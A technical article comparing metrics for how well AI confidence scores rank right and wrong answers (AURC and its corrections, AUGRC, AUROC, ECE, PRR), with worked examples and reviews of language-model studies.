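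Zhou and colleagues derive the weights for an unlimited population of answers. Let $u$ be the share of answers whose confidence is at least as high as that of a given answer. This is the coverage at which the system first gives that answer. The sum of $1/k$ from $j$ to $n$ then becomes an integral of $1/c$ from $u$ to 1, which equals $-\ln u$, so

$$\text{AURC} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\ln(u)\; e\bigr],$$

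where $e$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The weight $-\ln u$ averages 1 over all answers, so AURC is an error rate in which some errors count more than others. An error at the boundary of the top 1% counts 4.6 times as much as it would in the ordinary error rate. At the top 10% the factor is 2.3, and at the middle of the ranking it is 0.69. Near the bottom it approaches 0.

The logarithm grows without limit as $u$ approaches 0, so the largest weights are the hardest to estimate. The most confident answer in a test set might lie at the top 0.1% of the population, with a weight of 6.9, or only at the top 0.5%, with a weight of 5.3. By Zhou and colleagues' formula, the mean squared error of this answer's weight stays near 1.6 regardless of the test set's size. But the answer becomes a smaller part of the total as the test set grows, and they prove that the sample AURC converges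 to the population value, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln(n)/n}$. In small samples, the sample AURC is generally biased.

### Equal AUROC, different AURC

AURC and AUROC can disagree even when two methods score exactly the same answers. Suppose eight of ten answers are right and two are wrong, with no ties. There are 16 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. If the errors are at ranks 1 and 10, the error at rank 1 loses none of its eight comparisons and the error at rank 10 loses all eight, so right answers win 8 of the 16 pairs. If the errors are at ranks 5 and 6, each has four right answers above it and four below, and right answers again win 8 pairs. AUROC is 0.5 both times, but the AURCs are far apart:

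| Ranks of the two errors | AUROC | AURC | Selective risk at coverage 0.4 | Selective risk at coverage 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.250 | 0.111 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0 | 0.222 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.25 | 0.252 | 0.500 | 0.222 |

The last row shows that the two metrics can rank two methods in opposite orders. Errors at ranks 3 and 4 give a much worse AUROC than errors at ranks 1 and 10, but a better AURC.

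This happens because the metrics weight the same swap differently. Swapping an error with the correct answer ranked just below it raises AUROC by 1/16 anywhere in the ranking. The same swap lowers AURC by 0.1 between ranks 1 and 2, but by only 0.011 between ranks 9 and 10. Moving the errors from ranks 1 and 10 to ranks 5 and 6 shifts one down four places and the other up four. These shifts cancel in AUROC, but the shift down from rank 1 lowers AURC by 0.208, while the shift up from rank 10 raises it by 0.055.

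Such disagreements cannot occur when two models have the same accuracy and one model's ROC curve *dominates* the other's, meaning that it is at least as high everywhere. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) prove in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* that, for two models with the same accuracy, one ROC curve dominates the other exactly when that model's risk-coverage curve is at least as low everywhere. This holds whatever methods produce the confidence scores.

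To see why, take two methods, A and B, with the same numbers of right and wrong answers overall, and let each give its top $k$ answers. If A has the lower selective risk, it has given fewer wrong answers than B and therefore more right ones. On the ROC plot, A's point is then to the left of B's (a smaller share of the wrong answers) and above it (a larger share of the right ones). If this holds for every $k$, then by the time A has given as many wrong answers as B, it has given at least as many right ones, so its ROC curve is never below B's. The converse follows by the same reasoning. Both directions require equal accuracy, because otherwise the same number of wrong answers would be a different share of each method's total.

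When one curve dominates, both areas favour the same method, or at worst tie. In the example with two errors, the curves cross. Selective risk with errors at ranks 1 and 10 is higher than with errors at ranks 5 and 6 up to a coverage of 0.4, equal at 0.5, and lower from 0.6 to 0.9. The ROC curves also cross, at the point where each method has given half of the wrong answers and half of the right ones. Each area therefore offsets a gain in one part of the curve against a loss in another, and AURC gives far more weight to the top of the ranking.

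The two metrics have the same ideal ranking, which orders answers by their true probability of being correct, but they can differ on which imperfect ranking is better. *UtilityBench* includes a proof that the ideal ranking minimises expected AURC. If an answer is ranked above one that is more likely to be correct, swapping them gives the likelier error a smaller weight. The ideal ranking also has the lowest expected risk at every coverage, so over a large population its ROC curve dominates those of other rankings.

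Researchers disagree about whether AURC should weight confident errors so heavily. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that equal AUROC values can hide different concentrations of confident errors, so it relies mainly on a measure derived from AURC. This makes sense for malware, since an analyst is unlikely to review a confident mistake. Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, object that the order among very confident answers usually means little, so AURC may put its heaviest weights on noise. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider the weighting excessive and propose a different area, AUGRC, to correct it.

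Which ranking is better depends partly on the coverage a system will use. A company that automates only its most confident 40% of answers would do much better with the ranking that has errors at ranks 5 and 6, as its lower AURC suggests. At 90% coverage, the ranking with errors at ranks 1 and 10 has half the selective risk of the other, even though its AURC is twice as high.

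## Correcting AURC for base accuracy and for its weight on confident errors

At full coverage a system answers every question, so its risk-coverage curve always ends at its overall error rate. AURC therefore depends on how many answers are wrong as well as on how well the scores rank them. When two models differ in accuracy, one may have a lower AURC only because it makes fewer mistakes. Researchers have proposed several corrections for this difference in accuracy. They disagree about the heavy weight AURC puts on errors near the top of the ranking, which some of these corrections leave in place.

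### How accuracy enters the area

Let $e$ be the model's error rate. Scores unrelated to correctness have an expected AURC of $e$. A perfect ranking puts all the right answers first, so its selective risk stays at 0 up to a coverage of $1-e$. Every answer after that is wrong. At coverage $c$, the system has given wrong answers to a share $c-(1-e)$ of all questions, and its selective risk is $1-(1-e)/c$. The area under the curve is

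$$\text{AURC}^* = \int_{1-e}^{1}\left(1-\frac{1-e}{c}\right)dc = e + (1-e)\ln(1-e).$$

*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* gives this formula as an approximation to the exact sum. For a CIFAR-100 classifier with an error rate of about 29% on 10,000 images, the formula and the exact sum both give 0.048. On small test sets, the formula underestimates the exact sum. With four errors in ten answers, it gives 0.094, while the exact value is 0.113, which Separating reaches.

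Suppose one model gets 4% of its answers wrong and has random confidence scores, while another gets 30% wrong and ranks its answers perfectly. The first has an AURC of 0.040 and the second 0.050, so the model with useless confidence scores ranks higher. That ranking is plainly wrong as a comparison of confidence methods, though someone choosing between the two systems might agree with it, since the first makes far fewer errors at full coverage. Below a coverage of about 73%, the second has the lower selective risk, and below 70% it makes no errors.

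The problem is worst when most answers are wrong. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele et al., 2026) studies systems that search a database for the molecule that produced a mass spectrum. One of these systems ranks the right molecule first for only 13.1% of the test spectra. At that error rate, even perfect confidence scores would give an AURC of about 0.60, compared with 0.87 for random scores.

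### Subtracting the perfect ranking

*Excess-AURC* is AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ranking of the same answers. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* introduced it in 2018 to allow comparisons across problems. A perfect ranking scores 0 at any accuracy, which fixes one end of the scale.

The excess-AURC of a random ranking still depends on the error rate $e$. It equals $-(1-e)\ln(1-e)$, which is 0.039 at 4% errors and 0.250 at 30%. A method that ranks answers quite well for a model with 30% errors could therefore have a worse excess-AURC than a random ranking for a model with 4% errors. The value for a random ranking peaks at 0.368, when 63% of the answers are wrong, and falls to 0.230 at 90%.

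This also affects how to read some earlier figures. Rabanser and Papernot note that integrating their selective classification gap over all coverage levels gives excess-AURC. In the CIFAR-100 results, the small network had a much larger gap than ResNet-18, but part of that difference may come from the networks' different error rates. Comparing temperature scaling with the original scores is safer, because a single temperature leaves a network's predictions unchanged.

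### Rescaling between perfect and random

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, fix both ends of the scale by dividing excess-AURC by the value that a random ranking would get:

$$\text{normalised AURC} = \frac{\text{AURC}-\text{AURC}^*}{e-\text{AURC}^*}$$

For both the model with 4% errors and the model with 30% errors, a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random ranking scores 1. A ranking worse than random scores above 1. Jürgens and colleagues use the same formula under the name *relative AURC*. Their best method for judging whether the top-ranked molecule is right scores 0.347, which is easier to interpret than an AURC between 0.60 and 0.87.

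Cattelan and Silva needed such a scale to compare confidence scores across 84 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard test set of photographs. When they used the largest class probability as the confidence score, the highly accurate network EfficientNet-V2-XL had a normalised AURC of 0.440. The older, less accurate VGG16 had 0.184, so the ranking was much worse for the more accurate network. They then rescaled each network's raw class scores by their overall size and used the largest rescaled score as the confidence. This lowered the value for EfficientNet-V2-XL to 0.169, but nothing they tried noticeably improved the value for VGG16.

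AUROC also removes the effect of accuracy, and other researchers had recommended it for that reason. Cattelan and Silva object that a confidence method meant for selective prediction should be tuned for that task, and AUROC can improve while AURC gets worse. Normalised AURC always moves in the same direction as AURC if the answers stay fixed.

However, fixing the two ends of the scale doesn't make the values in between independent of accuracy. Suppose a confidence method has only two levels, and gives the high one to 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.80 whatever the model's accuracy. With the average over tied answers, the other metrics come out as follows:

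| Error rate | AUROC | AURC | Excess-AURC | Normalised AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 0.80 | 0.141 | 0.091 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.802 | 0.132 | 0.57 |

Normalised AURC hardly changes when the error rate is between 4% and 30%, but on a very hard test set it makes the same method look a good deal worse. Cattelan and Silva found that even after tuning, more accurate classifiers tended to have lower normalised AURC. They conclude that better classifiers are also better at predicting their own failures. They may well be right, though the metric itself could produce a little of the pattern.

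Neither correction changes the relative weights of the errors. For a fixed set of answers, excess-AURC subtracts a constant from AURC, and normalised AURC then divides the result by another constant. Both therefore rank confidence methods in the same order as AURC. In the example with two errors among ten answers, normalised AURC is 1.61 when the errors are at ranks 1 and 10, and 0.70 when they are at ranks 5 and 6. By this measure, the first ranking is much worse than random and the second is better, though both have an AUROC of 0.5.

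### Counting errors over all questions

Traub and colleagues trace the heavy weights to the denominator of selective risk. They consider selective risk the right quantity at a known threshold, for instance when a patient wants to know how far to trust a diagnosis the system has released. To average over thresholds, they prefer the *generalised risk* $E/N$, where $E$ is the number of wrong answers the system gives to all $N$ questions, including those it declines to answer.

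Generalised risk equals selective risk times coverage. It cannot exceed 0.01 at 1% coverage, so a single error among the few most confident answers no longer produces a high peak in the curve. The AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage.

It has a simple formula. Draw two answers at random and use the confidence of the second as the threshold. The second answer is equally likely to sit anywhere in the ranking, so this amounts to averaging over all levels of coverage. AUGRC is then the probability that the first answer is wrong and ranks above the second. If both are wrong, which has probability $(1-\text{acc})^2$, the first ranks higher half of the time. If the first is wrong and the second right, which has probability $\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})$, the wrong one ranks higher with probability $1-\text{AUROC}$. Adding the two cases gives

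$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2.$$

Traub and colleagues derive the same formula. They describe it as the probability that two random answers are both wrong, or that one is wrong and ranks above the other, which is right. Taken literally, this probability is twice the AUGRC, because it counts a pair in either order.

The formula treats the two rankings with errors at ranks 1 and 10 and at ranks 5 and 6 as equal, since they have the same accuracy and AUROC. The last ranking in this table has a third error:

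| Ranks of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | Excess-AURC | Normalised AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.272 | 1.61 | 0.100 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.118 | 0.70 | 0.100 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.194 | 0.82 | 0.165 |

(The AUGRC values come from the formula. Adding up ten bars, as for AURC, gives slightly higher values.) The ranking with three errors has lower accuracy and a lower AUROC than the one with errors at ranks 1 and 10, but AURC and both of its corrected forms still favour it because it has no error at rank 1. AUGRC cannot favour a ranking that is worse on both measures, because raising either accuracy or AUROC while the other stays fixed always lowers AUGRC.

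The formula also shows that AUGRC doesn't isolate the quality of the ranking. A random ranking scores $(1-\text{acc})/2$ and a perfect one $(1-\text{acc})^2/2$. A model with 4% errors and random confidence has an AUGRC of 0.020, while a model with 30% errors and perfect confidence has 0.045. The model with random confidence again gets the better (lower) score, but this time the result is intended, because Traub and colleagues want one number for the whole system.

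AUGRC depends on both accuracy and ranking, so a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. At an accuracy of 70% and an AUROC of 0.80, raising accuracy by one percentage point lowers AUGRC as much as raising AUROC by 0.018. At an accuracy of 96% and the same AUROC, the equivalent increase in AUROC is 0.058. Evaluators comparing confidence methods across models should therefore report accuracy and AUROC separately, because a method with better ranking may still have a worse AUGRC if its model is less accurate.

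### What changes when AUGRC replaces AURC

Traub and colleagues set out five requirements for a metric that covers all thresholds:

1. It should depend on both the model's accuracy and the quality of the ranking.
2. Improving one of these while the other stays fixed should improve the metric.
3. It should measure ranking quality by how far the ranking is from the ideal order, as AUROC does.
4. It should work with any kind of confidence score.
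5. It should work with other measures of error than right or wrong.

By their account, AUGRC meets all five, while AURC, excess-AURC and normalised AURC fail the second and third. AUROC fails the first and second because it leaves out accuracy, and the fifth because it requires right-or-wrong labels. The Brier score fails the second because it also depends on calibration, and the fourth because it can't be used with scores that aren't probabilities.

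Whether the first requirement applies depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Traub and colleagues defend it because changing the confidence method often changes the answers too, for instance when the new method needs a differently trained network. The same happens with language models when an evaluator samples several responses and takes the most common one as the answer. But an evaluator who compares token probability with stated confidence on one stored set of answers holds accuracy fixed. AUGRC and AUROC then rank the methods in the same order, and AUROC is easier to read.

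Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, once by AURC and once by AUGRC. They averaged the results over several training runs and over 500 random resamples of each test set. The top three scores differed between the two rankings on five of the six datasets. Tests on the resamples indicated that both rankings were stable, so the differences probably come from the metrics and not from chance. A paper's choice of metric can therefore decide which methods it recommends, though this result doesn't show that AUGRC gave the better ranking.

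One comparison on CIFAR-10 shows that a few images can determine which method has the better AURC. Deep Gamblers trains the network with an extra output for abstaining. Monte Carlo dropout runs a network repeatedly with random units switched off and measures how uncertain the averaged prediction is. Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and better AUROC, but Monte Carlo dropout had better AURC.

The cause was a few errors at the top of the first method's ranking. Its selective risk had four early peaks, all below about 27% coverage, and each came from a single error out of 446. Both methods' confident errors were on images with ambiguous or wrong labels, so some of these predictions may have been correct. With 10,000 images, a single error at rank 1 adds 0.00098 to AURC, nearly as much as all 446 errors would add together if they were ranked last (0.0010).

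Automatic grading creates the same risk in evaluations of language models. Evaluators who report AURC should therefore check the most confident errors by hand, which takes little time and can remove much of the uncertainty.

### When confident errors deserve more weight

If the labels are reliable, there are good reasons to care most about confident errors. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro test ten classifiers of Android apps on 30 months of data. They use excess-AURC as their main summary of risk because it emphasises the confident errors that get through without review.

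They decided against AUGRC as their main metric because it gives less weight to selective risk at low coverage, the region they care about. The choice made little difference in their data, since the two metrics ranked the methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

They also accept that excess-AURC still depends on the error rate, so they read it alongside the F1 score, which measures how well the classifier detects malware. To track how well the scores rank errors from month to month, they use AUROC instead, because excess-AURC could rise as new kinds of malware made the classifier less accurate, even if the ranking stayed as good as before.

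Herzog and colleagues' own deployment simulation gives a reason for caution about the weights. The target is to send 400 apps a month to analysts, which is 11.7% of arrivals on average, so the system accepts about 88%. At that threshold, the system accepts both an error at the very top of the ranking and one in the middle. Nothing suggests that the first does more harm, but AURC gives it many times more weight. Herzog and colleagues also report separate measures at the quota itself, which describe this use more directly.

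AURC's weights make more sense for a system that will release only a small share of its answers. They can also suit an evaluator who doesn't yet know the coverage and worries most about errors that no practical threshold would catch. AUGRC also gives confident errors more weight than doubtful ones, because they pass more thresholds, but never more than twice the weight of the average error, while AURC has no such limit.

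### The prediction-rejection ratio

Many papers on language models report the *prediction-rejection ratio* (PRR) instead of these areas. It has at least three possible versions, which can give conflicting results for the same ranking.

Malinin and Gales (2020) use an early version of AUGRC for speech recognition and machine translation in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*. They imagine passing the least confident outputs to a person who corrects them, and plot the remaining error over all inputs against the share passed on. Because the corrected outputs stay in the denominator, the remaining error is the generalised risk when outputs are labelled right or wrong, and the area under the curve is AUGRC.

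If the scores are random, the curve is a straight line from $e$ down to 0, with an area of $e/2$. If they are perfect, the curve falls in a straight line to 0 once the person has corrected a share $e$ of the outputs, with an area of $e^2/2$. PRR divides the improvement over random scores by the largest possible improvement:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{e/2 - \text{AUGRC}}{e/2 - e^2/2}$$

In the notation used here, the AUGRC formula reads $(1-\text{AUROC})\,e(1-e) + e^2/2$. Substituting it leaves

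$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}e(1-e) - (1-\text{AUROC})\,e(1-e)}{\tfrac{1}{2}e(1-e)} = 2\,\text{AUROC} - 1.$$

The error rate cancels, which agrees with Malinin and Gales's statement that the ratio is independent of classification performance. For right-or-wrong labels, this version is AUROC rescaled so that random scores get 0. It becomes useful when quality comes in degrees, as with translations, because AUROC needs pairs of right and wrong outputs to compare.

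Language model toolkits generally compute something else. *LM-Polygraph* (2023) describes a widely used toolkit for testing confidence methods, and defines the curve by the average quality of the answers that remain after rejection. The published code, *Source code for lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.pred_rej_area*, follows this definition. It adds up the quality of the retained answers and divides by their number. With right-or-wrong labels, the area over all levels of rejection is 1 − AURC, so the ratio becomes

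$$\text{PRR} = \frac{(1-\text{AURC})-(1-e)}{(1-\text{AURC}^*)-(1-e)} = 1 - \text{normalised AURC}.$$

This version has all the properties of normalised AURC, including its weight on confident errors. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of what makes language models uncertain, also averages over only the retained answers.

Published results show the difference. *TruthTorchLM* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) reports both AUROC and PRR for many confidence methods. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions answered by LLaMA-3 8B, a trained method called LARS had an AUROC of 0.861 and a PRR of 0.783. Malinin and Gales's version of PRR, which equals 2·AUROC − 1, would have been 0.722. AUROC and PRR also ranked two other methods differently, which could not have happened if the reported PRR were 2·AUROC − 1. SelfDetection, which needs several samples from the model, had the better AUROC (0.780 against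 0.763), while MARS, which uses the token probabilities of a single answer, had the better PRR (0.635 against 0.590).

A third version averages only over rejection shares up to a chosen limit, which several papers set at 50%. The LM-Polygraph code has an option for this. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) uses the 50% limit because rejecting more than half of the outputs is seldom practical. It follows *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* by Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024). *ReDAct* (2026), a study of language model agents that defer uncertain decisions, uses the same limit to keep excessive rejection from inflating the quality figures.

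This limit also changes the weights. All the answers in the more confident half of the ranking stay in at every coverage from 50% to 100%, so an error at rank 1 counts no more than one near the middle. Each error in that half counts about 1.39 times as much as the average error, and below the middle the weight falls to 0. The extra weight on the most confident errors, which Traub and colleagues criticise and Herzog and colleagues want, is gone. The example with two errors among ten answers shows how much this can matter:

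| Version of PRR (higher is better) | Errors at ranks 1 and 10 | Errors at ranks 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected answers stay in the total | 0 | 0 |
| Retained answers only, all levels of rejection | −0.61 | 0.30 |
| Retained answers only, up to 50% rejection | 0.37 | −0.42 |

The rankings score equally under the first version, and the other two versions put them in opposite orders. A PRR value is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper says which answers the average includes and where the curve stops.

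The following table sets out how all these metrics treat accuracy and confident errors, assuming right-or-wrong labels:

| Metric | What it removes | What it keeps | How it weights errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | Nothing | The full effect of accuracy | Very heavily near the top of the ranking |
| Excess-AURC | The area of a perfect ranking | A value for random scores that varies with accuracy | As AURC |
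| Normalised AURC | Differences in the scores of perfect and random rankings | Some effect of accuracy in between | As AURC |
| AUGRC | The extra weight on the most confident errors | The full effect of accuracy, by design | Evenly less from top to bottom |
| AUROC, and PRR with corrected answers in the total | The error rate | The order of right and wrong answers | The same for every wrongly ordered pair |
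| PRR on retained answers, all levels of rejection | As normalised AURC | As normalised AURC | As AURC |
| PRR on retained answers, up to 50% rejection | Differences in the scores of perfect and random rankings | Some effect of accuracy in between | Equally in the more confident half, then less and less |

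## What comparisons of language model confidence methods have found

Kim and Kang compared token probability with stated confidence on answers from five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used four question sets, which gave 20 pairings of model and question set with 734 to 1,155 answers each. They kept every answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and in the main experiment changed only the text in front of the answer when they computed its token probability.

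### One set of answers, two prompts

The split between ECE and AUROC after a bare question disappears after the prompt that originally produced the answers, which asks for a short guess and the probability that it is correct. Token probability is then better on both metrics:

| Confidence method | ECE | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 | 0.444 |
| Token probability after a bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 | 0.496 |
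| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 | 0.392 |

With each prompt, the method that is better on AUROC is also better on AURC. Individual models don't always follow the averages. Between the two prompts, the better method changed in 8 of the 20 pairings on ECE and in 8 on AUROC. These counts include only pairings where the 95% intervals ruled out a tie with both prompts.

Token probability has almost the same ECE with both prompts, but the scores mostly err in opposite directions. The average score is below accuracy in 18 of the 20 pairings after the bare question, and above it in all 20 after the original prompt. Which prompt gives the lower ECE therefore depends on how often the model is right. The original prompt gave the lower ECE in 8 of the 10 pairings with accuracy above 50%, and in none with accuracy below 50%.

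AUROC rose in all 20 pairings, so the original prompt must also have put the answers in a different order. To find out which part of the prompt was responsible, Kim and Kang added the parts one at a time. With only the question and the word "Guess:" before the answer, AUROC was 0.611. Adding an instruction to give only a short guess raised it to 0.719, and adding the rest of the answer format raised it to 0.759. Asking for a probability made almost no difference (0.757).

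A likely explanation is that a bare question doesn't specify the form of the reply. The model might start with a full sentence, so the probability of a one-word answer depends partly on how likely the model is to reply in one word. That likelihood varies between questions and may have little to do with whether the answer is right. When the prompt fixes the form, the probability can depend more on how the model chooses between possible answers.

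Two other results fit this explanation. When Kim and Kang turned two of the datasets into multiple-choice tests, both prompts asked for a single letter. Changing the prompt then moved the AUROC comparison by only 0.043 on average, compared with 0.189 in the main experiment, and never changed which method was better. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, divided the probability of a reply by the total probability of all permitted replies, which removes the effect of probability assigned to other text. For Gemma-3-4B, this raised average AUROC over seven tasks from 0.538 to 0.748. For GLM-4-9B, the average barely changed (0.791 to 0.792), perhaps because that model already kept to the permitted replies.

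Computing token probabilities after the prompt that generated the answers may in itself also help them rank those answers. Kim and Kang produced a second set of answers with the short-guess instruction alone. The token probabilities of these answers had an AUROC of 0.775 after that instruction, 0.730 after the prompt that also asks for a probability, and 0.573 after the bare question. An evaluator who reports that token probability ranks answers badly should therefore say which prompt came before the answers.

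### Three methods on hand-graded trivia answers

*ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new family of metrics and compares three confidence methods on 455 TriviaQA questions. *Sequence probability* multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. The *true/false check* shows the model its own answer and uses the probability it gives to the word "True" as the score. The third method is stated confidence. On 256 questions, every model's answer matched a reference answer, and the researchers graded the answers to the other 199 by hand.

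For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the three metrics give three different orders:

| Confidence method | Error rate | ECE | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 6.4% | 0.066 | 0.855 | 0.015 |
| True/false check | 6.4% | 0.053 | 0.813 | 0.031 |
| Stated confidence | 5.9% | 0.049 | 0.743 | 0.016 |

ECE puts stated confidence first and sequence probability last, and AUROC has exactly the reverse order. AURC agrees with AUROC that sequence probability is best but puts the true/false check last. (The error rates differ slightly because asking for a stated confidence requires a different prompt, which changes some answers.)

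This reversal depends on fewer than 30 wrong answers, because the error rate was about 6% on 455 questions. On a test set of this size, a single error at the top of the confidence ranking adds 0.015 to AURC. That is as much as the entire AURC of sequence probability, and nearly the whole difference between sequence probability and the true/false check.

The result also depends on how the answers are graded. Estienne and colleagues repeated the evaluation with another language model grading the answers that didn't match a reference. The error rate for sequence probability rose from 6.4% to 8.6%, about ten more wrong answers. Sequence probability went from the worst ECE of the three methods to the best (0.062), so it was now best on both ECE and AUROC. Stated confidence now had the best AURC.

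For some models, all three metrics rank the confidence methods in the same order. GLM-4.6V-Flash got 20.9% of the questions wrong under each method. For this model, sequence probability ranks first (ECE 0.094, AUROC 0.924, AURC 0.052), stated confidence second (0.131, 0.790, 0.070), and the true/false check last (0.209, 0.432, 0.397).

Estienne and colleagues tested seven models on TriviaQA and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. All three metrics chose the same best method for three of the seven models on TriviaQA and for five on MMLU. Each method came first this often in the 14 comparisons:

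| Confidence method | Best ECE | Best AUROC | Best AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| True/false check | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Stated confidence | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The AURC column is the least reliable. For Ministral-3-8B on TriviaQA, the paper reports an AURC of 0.673 for stated confidence, but at that model's error rate of 23.1%, even the worst possible ranking would have an AURC of only 0.57. Other AURC values may be wrong too.

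### Comparisons with more methods

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten confidence methods with 11 models on four sets of open-ended questions. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the instruction-tuned models had these results:

| Confidence method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Attention score | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| P(IK), a trained probe | 0.08 | 0.82 |
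| Separate trained classifier | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| SAPLMA, a trained probe | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Sequence likelihood after Platt scaling | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| True/false check | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Boosted token probability | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Stated confidence | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The two methods with the best ECE have the worst AUROC. Both compute a statistic from the network's internal activity. Because this statistic isn't a probability, Xia and colleagues had to rescale it to lie between 0 and 1, and the low ECE may reflect where the rescaled values happened to fall. Boosted token probability, a variant that accounts for several likely tokens, has the second-best AUROC and nearly the worst ECE. Platt scaling lowered the ECE of sequence likelihood from 0.41 to 0.26 and, as expected, left its AUROC at 0.83.

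The metrics don't always conflict in this table, since stated confidence does badly on both and the two probes do well on both. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer will be right. Probes have an advantage here because they learn from labelled answers, which the true/false check and stated confidence don't use. This training can improve both the ranking and the values of the scores.

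Xia and colleagues also show that a method can do well on both metrics without using the answer. They simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each. They gave all ten answers to a question the same score, equal to the chance of getting that question right, and this score had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Such a score would be useful for deciding which questions to pass to a person but useless for choosing among several answers to the same question, and neither metric measures this limitation.

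Most of these comparisons use short answers. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) studied answers with long chains of reasoning, mostly to science questions. They generated 685,000 responses with up to 20 models on seven datasets, and stored the responses so that every method scored the same text. The average response length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions.

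One comparison covered stated confidence, the true/false check, a score that combines token probabilities, and agreement among ten responses. Only agreement was well calibrated. Stated confidence clustered at a few high values, and for instruction-tuned models it showed no relation to accuracy.

This verdict is about calibration only. Müller and colleagues report AUROC for completeness but don't use it to judge the methods. They also distrust ECE by itself, because nearly constant scores like Flat's can get a good ECE, so they look at plots of accuracy against confidence and summarise each plot by the correlation between the two across bins.

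That correlation measures something between calibration and discrimination. It is high when accuracy rises steadily with confidence, so the success of agreement probably extends to ranking. But it would be 1 even if accuracy were always 0.3 below confidence, which is severe overconfidence. It also can't replace AUROC, because every non-empty bin counts equally, however many answers it holds.

### How training moves ECE and AUROC

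The way a model was trained can matter as much as the choice of confidence method. In a separate experiment, Müller and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter and used the letter's probability as the score. In most model families, the instruction-tuned version had a worse ECE than the base version because it often put nearly all the probability on one letter. Among models trained to reason at length, the pattern varied by developer. gpt-oss and Magistral also concentrated the probability on one letter, while scores from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 stayed spread out. The comparison is observational, so it can't show which part of the training caused these differences.

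Xie and colleagues controlled the training themselves. They started from Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained three versions on the same data. *Supervised fine-tuning* teaches the model to reproduce given answers. *GRPO* is a form of reinforcement learning that raises the probability of responses with above-average rewards. *DPO* trains the model to prefer the better of two responses. The averages over seven tasks were:

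| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning improved both ECE and AUROC on every task. DPO improved ECE but lowered AUROC.

Xie and colleagues attribute the reductions in ECE from GRPO and DPO to higher accuracy. When a model is overconfident throughout, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so each percentage point gained in accuracy lowers ECE by 0.01 if the confidence scores don't change. GRPO raised accuracy by 2.4 points and lowered ECE by 0.028, so accuracy could account for most of the reduction. DPO raised accuracy by 3.1 points and lowered ECE by 0.046, so accuracy could account for about two thirds of it.

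Almost all of the average fall in AUROC after DPO comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where AUROC dropped from 0.773 to 0.629 while ECE improved from 0.069 to 0.047. On the other six tasks, gains and losses in AUROC nearly cancel. The model got only about 6% of the GSM8K problems wrong, so much of the result again depends on a small number of errors.

### How far score level explains the disagreements

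Much of the disagreement comes from how high the scores are overall. Stated confidence is usually high. In Kim and Kang's study, it averaged 0.913 for right answers and 0.813 for wrong ones, on questions that the models got right only about half the time, so its ECE was poor. In Estienne and colleagues' study, stated confidence had the best ECE only for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two most accurate models on both datasets. When a model is nearly always right, high scores match its accuracy, so the ECE of stated confidence improves even if the scores rank answers no better.

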